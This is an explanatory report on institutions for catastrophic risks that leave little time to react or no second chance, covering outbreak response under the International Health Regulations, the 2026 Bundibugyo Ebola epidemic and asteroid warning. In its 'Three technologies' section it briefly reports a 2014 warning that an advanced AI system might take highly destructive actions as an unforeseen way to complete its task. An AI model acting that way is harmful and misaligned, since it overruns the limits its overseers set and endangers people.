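# Designing institutions for catastrophic risks that leave little time to react and no second chance

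## Which risks leave little time to react and no second chance?

A global catastrophe is an event that severely harms people across much of the world, though authors set different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Governments already have institutions to deal with some of the dangers that could cause either, and many of these institutions focus on natural hazards. Health agencies track disease outbreaks, seismologists issue tsunami warnings, and astronomers catalogue asteroids. Since 1945, people have created new dangers, beginning with nuclear weapons, and researchers have been asking how well institutions built for natural hazards would cope with them.

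A danger can defeat an institution by leaving too little time to react or by leaving no second chance. The window for action runs from the first detectable sign of a threat to the point after which nobody can stop the harm. It is too short if it closes before officials have noticed the threat, decided what to do and done it. There is no second chance if the harm is irreversible, and in the worst case nobody survives to learn from it. The scenarios that worry people most tend to have both properties, which is probably why people easily confuse them, but real cases can have one without the other.

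### Fast harms and final harms

Earthquakes leave little time to react, but they do allow a second chance. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs an automatic system called ShakeAlert, which warns people once a fault has begun to slip. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* estimates that in the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, people would have had between zero and twenty seconds of warning before the strongest shaking. Yet a region recovers from an earthquake, and engineers can study the collapsed buildings before the next one.

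Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, also leave little time to react but do allow a second chance. On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Many network operators were blocking its traffic within the hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that even the earliest blocking came long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed, but people were able to clean up afterwards. An ordinary epidemic usually leaves weeks to react, and it also leaves survivors who can prepare for the next one.

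Climate change, by contrast, unfolds slowly enough that nobody has to make a decision in ten minutes, but the loss of an ice sheet can't be undone. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, describe evidence that part of West Antarctica's ice may already be in irreversible retreat. Its collapse could destabilise the rest of the ice sheet and raise the sea by about three metres over centuries to millennia.

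A large nuclear war would leave little time to react and possibly no second chance. An engineered pandemic, which starts from a pathogen somebody has modified, might do the same, though people would have days or weeks to react. Whether it could end humanity or would kill a great many people without doing so is conjecture.

Whether a loss is final depends on who is harmed, since every death is final for the person who dies. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal harm destroys its target or cripples it so badly that it can never again live the sort of life it aspires to. Genocide is local and terminal, while a world war fought with conventional weapons is global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom reserved the term "existential" for risks that are both global and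 terminal, and "no second chance" is true without qualification only of these. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be appalling, but the survivors could learn from it. Bostrom's scheme does not sort risks by speed, so existential risks include both sudden extinctions, which he called bangs, and gradual declines, which he called whimpers.

### The time budget

An institution is fast enough when the time it needs to detect a threat, plus the time to decide, plus the time to act, comes to less than the window. That sum is its response time. Lenton and colleagues built a similar comparison into a definition of an emergency, E:

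E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome, D the damage, τ the reaction time after an alert, and T the time left to prevent the outcome. If τ/T is greater than 1, people have lost control. Because τ is measured from the alert, slow detection reduces T.

The ratio of the time needed to react to the time left shows how it can already be too late to prevent a slow harm. Lenton and colleagues estimate that the world needs at least 30 years to reach net zero emissions, while the time left to prevent some tipping points may have shrunk towards zero. People can still influence how fast the harm unfolds. Ice loss that might take ten thousand years at 1.5 °C of warming could take less than a thousand above 2 °C.

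A nuclear attack on the United States would leave only minutes to react. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Identifying the attack, briefing the president and launching a reply would use up most of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. But this limit applies only if the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land. American submarines might well survive the attack, and a president who relies on them can wait, which also protects against false alarms. The time available to react therefore depends partly on what people have arranged beforehand.

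Threats that spread are harder to plan for because they grow while the institution is still responding. If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). Ten doublings multiply them by 1,024, so a threat that doubles every 3 days grows about a thousandfold during a 30-day delay. One that doubles every hour grows that much in 10 hours, between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

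Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before restrictions took hold. Early estimates from China had suggested 6 to 7 days. They also found that a new measure took at least nine days to show in the figures. An infected person needed about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital, where most testing then took place. In nine days, cases could double three times, growing eightfold before anyone could tell whether a measure was working. An official relying on the early estimates would have expected less than a threefold rise.

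| Threat | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, on early estimates from China | 6–7 days | 60–70 days |
| COVID-19 in Europe before restrictions | about 3 days | about 30 days |
| Hypothetical fast threat | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Code Red, a computer worm of 2001 | 37 minutes | about 6 hours |

The Slammer computer worm spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red. No threat keeps doubling forever, but most of the damage has usually happened by the time growth slows. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks, and an epidemic slows when there are too few people left to infect.

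By the same arithmetic, a bigger institution is hardly better than a small one against very fast growth unless it also starts sooner. Suppose health officers notice an outbreak at 100 cases and can manage contact tracing for up to 10,000. Cases can then grow by a factor of 100, or between six and seven doublings, before they exceed that capacity. This takes about 20 days at COVID-19's pace, and under 7 hours if cases double hourly. Hiring twice as many tracers adds one doubling time, which is three days for COVID-19 and one hour for the faster threat. Catching the outbreak at 50 cases instead of 100 adds the same amount of time.

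### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom's case against relying on existing institutions rests on irreversibility and hardly at all on speed. He began by observing that people have met dangerous animals, poisonous foods, earthquakes, wars and epidemics many times, and that trial and error has shaped their attitudes to such hazards. His list of familiar hazards also includes the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Bhopal gas leak, so he was separating kinds of disaster that people have lived through from kinds that nobody has, rather than natural disasters from technological ones. He thought that, apart from a species-destroying comet or asteroid, humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, and certainly none that it could do anything about.

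From this he concluded that the reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") is unworkable for existential risks. He wanted foresight instead, and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs. He was more guarded about institutions, writing that we "cannot necessarily rely" on the institutions, norms and security policies that grew out of other risks, which leaves open that some of them might be adequate.

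It is hard to dispute that nobody can learn from their own extinction. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, illustrate this with a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table, an outcome they call ruin. The gambler has no evidence that the game is deadly until he is ruined. Taleb and colleagues also stress that small chances of ruin add up. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin ten thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of being ruined, and the probability approaches certainty if the gambling continues.

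Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, which seems to mean that any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. This is less useful to a government because it may face several such chances at once, some created by its own precautions, and would have no way to choose among them. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, offers a more workable version. He argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience with them, rather than uncertainty as such. Precaution still requires careful analysis, he adds, because a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

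Some learning may still be possible. Bostrom himself noted that small meteor impacts help people estimate the odds of a large one. Near misses might help in the same way with other risks, though he saw no precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

### A problem for governments

The argument reached policymakers in 2014. Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) was a chapter in the evidence volume of the annual report by the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser. The same year, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published a policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord are among the brief's seven authors, so the three texts are better read as the work of one school of thought than as independent findings.

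Beckstead and Ord set natural risks aside because humans have survived them for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 2 per cent. *Homo erectus* survived for some 1.8 million years, which would be similarly unlikely at 1 in 5,000 per century (just under 3 per cent, although they give both results as below 2). The natural rate is therefore probably below 1 in 5,000 per century. There is no comparable survival record for risks from technology. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

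Both texts argued that if governments cannot rely on trial and error, they have to investigate possible existential risks and prepare responses while the threat is still speculative. Both also discussed speed, but they meant how fast a technology arrives, whereas the time budget above concerns how fast a disaster unfolds. The brief's example is the atomic bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima six years after Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. A government that waits until a technology is about to exist may be too late to write the rules, and may then respond hours or weeks too late when something goes wrong.

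The world gets too little protection against catastrophic risks, despite the high stakes, because such protection is a global public good that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Within a country, the government solves this problem by taxing people to pay for things like national defence. There is no world government to do the same among countries.

How hard it is to get countries to provide a global public good depends on the good. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary on the Bali climate talks, compares several. Deflecting an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years would take only one successful effort, and one country would gain enough to pay for it alone. Eradicating smallpox required every country's help because success depended on the weakest link; the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Cutting emissions depends on the sum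 of everyone's efforts, and each country does better by leaving the work to others. Preventing an engineered pandemic looks most like eradicating smallpox, because one reckless laboratory could be enough to start one.

The shortage of protection is made worse because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and have no vote. The Future of Humanity Institute calls this protection an "intergenerational public good". Lobbying adds to the shortage, because regulators and industry bear the costs of safety rules, while the benefits are spread thinly over everybody and are nearly invisible when the rules work.

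Still, a government could find the present effort too small without caring about the distant future. The brief takes world output of $70 trillion a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, which gives all future economic activity a present value above $2,000 trillion. If a global catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that, and has a 10 per cent probability spread evenly over a century, the expected loss is about $200 billion a year. The 10 per cent came from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, so the result is only as reliable as their guesses; at 1 per cent it would be $20 billion. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, likewise conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more. They think democratic governments could accept that reasoning, whereas an appeal to the interests of all future people could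 demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

### Three technologies

Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria altered by people, for instance to spread more easily or kill more often. Natural selection limits how destructive a germ can be, because one that wipes out its hosts dies out too, but laboratory work can remove that limit. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original virus. If a pathogen had a long incubation period without symptoms, much of the time available to react would pass before anyone noticed an outbreak.

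Advanced AI here means systems that can reason and plan across the whole range of human activities. The 2014 texts warned that rapid progress could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and the brief added that a system might take highly destructive actions simply because they were an unforeseen way to complete its task. Both said such systems existed only in very primitive forms, which is no longer true.

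Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often with sulphate particles in the high atmosphere. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that a single nation or even a wealthy individual could in principle deploy it, and that stopping suddenly might cause catastrophic warming. The short time to react would therefore begin when somebody interrupts the programme, possibly decades after the decision to start it.

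## How do public-health bodies handle outbreaks?

Governments have had more practice with infectious disease than with any other fast-moving danger. Health ministries investigate outbreaks every year, and 196 states are parties to the International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted the first version in 1951 and rewrote it in 2005, after the new disease SARS had spread through more than two dozen countries. In *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci describe the IHR as the only international legal framework for dealing with the spread of disease between countries.

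The Ebola epidemic that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared in May 2026 passed through every stage of this system. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus killed 30 to 50 per cent of patients in two earlier outbreaks, and there is no licensed vaccine or treatment for it.

### From the clinic to the ministry

First, a clinician has to suspect something unusual in a patient with a fever. The IHR set no deadline for this, and the clinician usually has little evidence, because Bundibugyo disease starts with the same fever, headache and muscle pain as malaria. The first patient known at the time was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April 2026. WHO received an alert on 5 May, after four health workers in the mining area of Mongbwalu had died within four days. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the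 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) found that a warning about unexplained deaths appeared on social media the same day. The official provincial alert followed on 8 May.

A laboratory then has to identify the germ. The provincial laboratory in Bunia ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all came back negative. Akande, Bright and colleagues (2026) report in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that the test worked as intended, but its makers had designed it for Zaire ebolavirus, the species behind most outbreaks. They think the negative results may have steered clinicians towards diagnoses such as malaria. Samples then had to travel about 3,000 kilometres to the national laboratory in Kinshasa. On 14 May, scientists there found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples, and they identified it as Bundibugyo in only 16 hours by sequencing its genome.

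The national authority decides whether there is an outbreak. Under the International Health Regulations, officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. The Congolese health ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May, one day after the positive results. Akem and Oben count 20 days from the first known symptoms to those results, so nearly all the delay came before anyone had a positive test.

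The real delay was much longer, since the virus had been spreading for about three months before the ministry could declare an outbreak. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa announced that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). Clinicians had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid.

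### Notifying WHO

National officials decide whether to notify WHO by answering four questions from an annex to the IHR: whether the event is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, and might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The deadline is 24 hours after officials have assessed the event, so a government can meet it even if the disease has already spread undetected for three months.

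WHO staff also follow news reports and rumours, so they can learn of an outbreak before a government notifies them. They can ask the government to confirm a report, and it must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. This informal route mattered in 2026, when WHO had known of the deaths in Mongbwalu since 5 May. WHO published its first notice on the outbreak after deciding that there was an international emergency, and its staff were then still following up the official notification with both Congo and Uganda.

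WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its government's consent. Under the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), WHO must offer to help assess the outbreak, but the government may decline. If it does, and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Otherwise, WHO must not make official notifications generally available to other states until it declares an emergency or one of a few other conditions applies. Confidentiality presumably makes governments more willing to report, since news of an outbreak can reduce their trade and tourism, but it also means that other countries may learn of a danger later than WHO does.

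### Declaring an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice before deciding. The affected country can object but cannot veto the decision.

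WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency on 17 May 2026, although WHO's outbreak notice dates the decision to 16 May. The evidence was still limited. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much bigger than reported. Tedros did not wait for the Emergency Committee, which met two days later. The International Health Regulations allow this when the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, and the committee then advises on how countries should respond.

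Those recommendations followed on 22 May. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so somebody has to review the evidence again. At the time of the declaration, WHO had advised Congo and Uganda to isolate patients until they tested negative twice, at least 48 hours apart, and to monitor the patients' contacts for 21 days. It asked all other countries to keep their borders open, because travel bans push people towards crossings where nobody checks them.

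None of this is binding. WHO cannot order a state to isolate patients, close an airport or reopen one. New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, describes it as a secretariat "without authority to compel action by countries". A government that restricts international traffic more tightly than WHO advises must give its reasons within 48 hours, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

Some people who have studied emergency declarations think they come too late to be the main trigger for action. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an October 2026 report on mpox by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had earlier reviewed the handling of COVID-19. The mpox virus had caused sporadic outbreaks in Africa for over 50 years before WHO declared an emergency in 2022. There were signs of a new variant by 2023, but WHO did not make its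 second declaration until August 2024. Els Torreele, who wrote the report, still wants WHO to raise the alarm when an outbreak is out of control, but considers it wasteful to begin acting so late.

### COVID-19 and the lost month

In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments lost more time after WHO declared an international emergency than WHO lost before declaring it. On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan sent urgent notices to hospitals about pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO picked up reports of the cluster the next day and asked China about it on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. On 20 January, Chinese officials publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

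The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, as China was locking down Wuhan, and its members could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared one. By then there were nearly 100 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

Most governments still did not act. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, and Britain did so on 23 March, more than seven weeks after the declaration. Many governments moved only after 11 March, when Tedros began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the IHR at the time.

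The Independent Panel reviewed this record in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021). It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first committee meeting, about a week before it did, and could have told countries sooner to assume that the virus spread between people. It was harsher about what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which many countries chose to wait and see. At the pace of Europe's first wave, a week's delay meant about five times as many cases. Countries that acted early had often been through SARS or a similar outbreak.

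| | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| First patient known at the time falls ill | December 2019 | 24 April 2026 |
| WHO first hears of the outbreak | 31 December 2019 | 5 May 2026 |
| Laboratory identifies the virus | by 9 January 2020 | 14 May 2026 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 30 January 2020 | 17 May 2026 |
| Days from WHO's first alert to declaration | 30 | 12 |

WHO was clearly quicker in 2026. But the decision was also easier, because everyone knew that Ebola passes between people and kills a large share of its victims, whereas in January 2020 nobody knew how dangerous the coronavirus was.

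### New rules since COVID-19

WHO's member states responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by amending the International Health Regulations and negotiating a separate treaty. They proposed or endorsed more than 300 amendments and adopted a small fraction of them on 1 June 2024. The adopted amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only if an event is already an international emergency, is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and coordinated international action involving the whole of government. Because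 high risk is enough, the Director-General can act before these harms occur. Tedros decided in May 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

It is not yet clear what a pandemic emergency would change in practice. Habibi and colleagues expect it to trigger obligations under the new treaty, but call this largely uncertain. Each state must now name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. Many countries had left this to the national health agency, which Habibi and colleagues say proved problematic, especially in acute emergencies. A new committee will help states carry out the rules but cannot enforce them. The amendments also oblige WHO to work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines. Habibi and colleagues fear this may be a "poisoned chalice", since WHO controls neither patents nor prices.

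The amendments did little about the delays that the Independent Panel had identified. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The negotiators changed one word, from "may" to "should", in the provision on WHO sharing information with other states when a government refuses its help. They kept the 24-hour deadline for notification, which still runs from the assessment.

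Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not opt out. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject these amendments, according to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Eleven of the 196 parties did so, including the United States and Italy, New Vision reported. The US health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments risked undermining the US's right to set its own health policy, according to 9colonne. South Centre considers the rejections misguided, and it is hard to find anything in the text that would let WHO overrule a government. States that rejected the amendments are still bound by the earlier version, including its duty to notify.

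The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty, binds only the states that ratify it. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. States cannot sign it until the assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products companies develop from them.

Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences so that others could develop tests and vaccines. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries have reason to want this in writing, because after the mpox emergency of 2022, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines while Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May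 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The manufacturers' commitment would not have applied to Bundibugyo in any case, because it requires a pandemic emergency, although the annex may add provisions for lesser emergencies.

### Uganda and the Congo

The same virus reached two neighbouring countries in 2026, with very different results. In Uganda, an elderly man from Congo entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died three days later. On 15 May a laboratory found Bundibugyo virus in a stored sample. The health ministry quarantined his contacts and had an isolation unit ready within six hours, according to its incident commander in Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026). It sent surveillance teams to border districts the same day and set up mobile laboratories in two border towns within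 24 hours. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported, and two deaths.

Health authorities normally wait 42 days after the last case, twice the longest incubation period, before they declare an Ebola outbreak over. Uganda's government announced the end of its outbreak early, and allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that WHO defended the decision. WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, confirmed the end in late August after the full 42 days (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown*, 2026).

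Confirmed cases in Congo rose from eight on 15 May to 125 on 27 May and about 4,200 by 10 August. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that the count had passed 12,000 a week later. Some areas had seen a slight decline by then, but the virus was still spreading in 48 health zones.

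Experience cannot explain the difference, although Ugandan officials credit it, because this was Uganda's ninth Ebola outbreak and Congo's seventeenth. Only months earlier, Congo had ended an outbreak in the central province of Kasai within three months, with 64 cases.

The size of the outbreak when it was discovered probably explains more. Uganda knew about its first two patients within days of their arrival and could trace most of the people they had met. Congo had 246 suspected cases on the day it declared the outbreak. By August, between 60 and 70 per cent of its new patients were people nobody had been monitoring as contacts.

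The places also differed in ways that no health ministry could quickly change. Ituri province, where the epidemic began, had more than 270,000 displaced people, and fighting kept response teams and laboratory samples from moving. Some health workers went on strike because nobody had paid them. On 21 May, after rumours about the disease spread, people set fire to two treatment tents at a hospital in Rwampara while six patients were inside. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. Patients outside these centres are more likely to infect relatives and neighbours.

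There are too many differences to tell from this comparison how much Uganda's speed contributed. Kenya and Nigeria also reported cases later in the year, and by mid-November both had begun their own 42-day countdowns. Outside the conflict area, then, ordinary methods such as tracing contacts and isolating patients seem to have worked even without a vaccine, as long as health workers found the first cases early.

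### Targets for speed

Public-health bodies have begun to set themselves deadlines for responding to outbreaks. The most widely used is the 7-1-7 target, which Tom Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation in New York, proposed in 2021. Under this target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within one day and complete the first response measures within another seven.

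Bochner and colleagues (2023) assessed 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against targets for detection, notification and response. The countries met the detection target in 54 per cent of events, the notification target in 71 per cent, the response target in 49 per cent and all three in 27 per cent. These countries had volunteered to measure themselves, so average performance elsewhere may well be worse.

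The Ebola epidemic also shows how hard the first target is to measure. Counting from the first patient known in May, Congo took 11 days to pick up the first signal and 20 to identify an ebolavirus. Counting from February, it took about three months. A country can appear to have met the target until somebody discovers an earlier case, and countries that investigate thoroughly will tend to find more such cases.

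The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The results for Bundibugyo are mixed. WHO approved a first laboratory test for emergency use on 2 July 2026, 49 days after scientists identified the virus, and had approved three by late August. But none of the rapid tests that work without a laboratory was good enough to recommend. In late November, more than six months after the declaration, the Emergency Committee was still calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments.

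The newest and most ambitious target is in a five-year strategy that WHO (2026) published in October 2026 for its centre for epidemic intelligence. WHO wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. There are no results yet, and how realistic the target is depends largely on what counts as appearance. Somebody infected with Bundibugyo virus can go up to 21 days without symptoms, so no clinic could find the first patient within a day of infection. A day from the first suspicious cluster of illness is more realistic, though in Congo the first positive test came nine days after the first alert.

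### What regular practice provides

Because outbreaks are frequent, health ministries can justify permanent staff and laboratories. The people who trace contacts during an Ebola epidemic work on measles or cholera in other years, so ministries don't have to recruit and train them after an epidemic is detected. Small outbreaks also let health workers and officials find mistakes while the harm is limited. Ugandan officials had learned from earlier outbreaks that the first 72 hours matter most, and had their procedures ready when the laboratory called.

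Shared laboratories let countries benefit from one another's work. Within a week of the Bundibugyo genome's publication, manufacturers had adapted existing test equipment and laboratories had identified suitable tests. Testing in Congo later grew from one site to 19 laboratories that could together process more than 3,000 tests a day. Building this capacity from nothing during an epidemic would have been much harder.

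But the same practice leaves the system best prepared for the kinds of outbreak that have happened most often. The large West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 created a market for tests for Zaire ebolavirus, which is why the laboratory in Bunia had one. Bundibugyo had caused only two small outbreaks, and Akande and colleagues found that none of 94 products in development against Ebola and related viruses was specifically for it. They recommend tests that recognise whole families of viruses, or all the likely causes of a fever, rather than a separate test for every rare virus, because the next outbreak may involve yet another. Clinics would use these broader tests every day, so the equipment would already be in place when something unfamiliar arrives.

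Such readiness costs money even in years without outbreaks. According to Akande and colleagues, recorded worldwide spending on research into Ebola tests was $8.3 million in 2023, all of it from US government agencies. International aid for health then fell by 21 per cent in one year, mainly because the United States cut its contributions by two thirds. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened the world's ability to detect outbreaks. Congo's epidemic began the following year, but nobody can tell how much sooner an intact aid programme would have found it, because the wrong test in Bunia and a war in the province may also have delayed detection.

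## How do asteroid and tsunami programmes work?

Dangerous asteroids and ocean-wide tsunamis are much rarer than outbreaks, so the people who warn of them get little practice with real events. Both warning programmes grew out of research, in astronomy and seismology, and became protective institutions once governments gave the researchers targets and a duty to report. Astronomers can have decades to act on a warning, while the duty officer at a tsunami centre may have minutes.

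### Finding the asteroids

In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue within ten years every asteroid and comet wider than 1 kilometre whose orbit crosses the Earth's. An object that size could do damage worldwide. NASA opened an office for the work in 1998, according to *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, an audit by the agency's inspector general. In 2005 Congress extended the search to objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, and set a goal of cataloguing 90 per cent of them by 2020.

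Astronomers have found roughly 95 per cent of the large objects, but they missed the second goal by a wide margin. NASA estimated that it had identified about 44 per cent of the objects above 140 metres by September 2024, Inside Outer Space reported from a congressional hearing. Astronomers can estimate how many are missing from how often their telescopes find objects already in the catalogue. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that Amy Mainzer, who leads NASA's next survey mission, blamed a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes in her testimony. NASA's Office of Inspector General has also warned that shortages of staff and money could hold the programme back.

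Mainzer's mission, NEO Surveyor, is an infrared space telescope built to find asteroids that ground telescopes miss in the glare of the Sun. NASA (2026) plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and announced in October 2026 that its sunshade was ready. China also intends to build a warning network, which would include spacecraft watching the same blind spot (Jones, 2026). At the start of December 2026, astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 2,221 objects that could hit the Earth, though the chance is tiny for nearly all of them.

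### From a point of light to a warning

Survey telescopes photograph the sky night after night, and software picks out points that move. Observatories send the positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which posts them online so that other astronomers, including amateurs, can look for the same object. Three centres, one at NASA, one at ESA and one in Italy, then each calculate the orbit independently and publish the probability of an impact.

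The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which had 61 members in 28 countries in early 2025, issues formal warnings. It notifies the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs governments. It also notifies the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where national space agencies discuss what a spacecraft could do. IAWN and SMPAG agreed the thresholds for these steps years before they were needed.

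| Chance of impact | Other conditions | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Wider than about 10 metres | IAWN issues a formal warning |
| Above 1% | Wider than 50 metres, impact within 50 years | SMPAG starts planning possible missions |
| Above 10% | Wider than about 20 metres, impact within 20 years | Planning for an impact on the ground |

As observations improve, the estimated probability of an asteroid impact often rises before it falls, which can look like growing danger. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 13,000 / 1,300,000, or 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent, although the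 asteroid has not changed course. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the system's first real test. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a placement at NASA, reconstructed the response from 900 emails and interviews with 36 experts. The dates and probabilities below come mainly from Borzych (2025), *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*.

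| Date | Chance of impact in December 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | A telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The estimate keeps rising |
| 27 January | just over 1% | All three centres agree that it has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
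| 20–21 February | below 1% | New observations rule out most of the impact paths |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. The object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was about 40 metres wide and flattened trees up to 35 kilometres away, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). So 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city, but it was never a threat to humanity.

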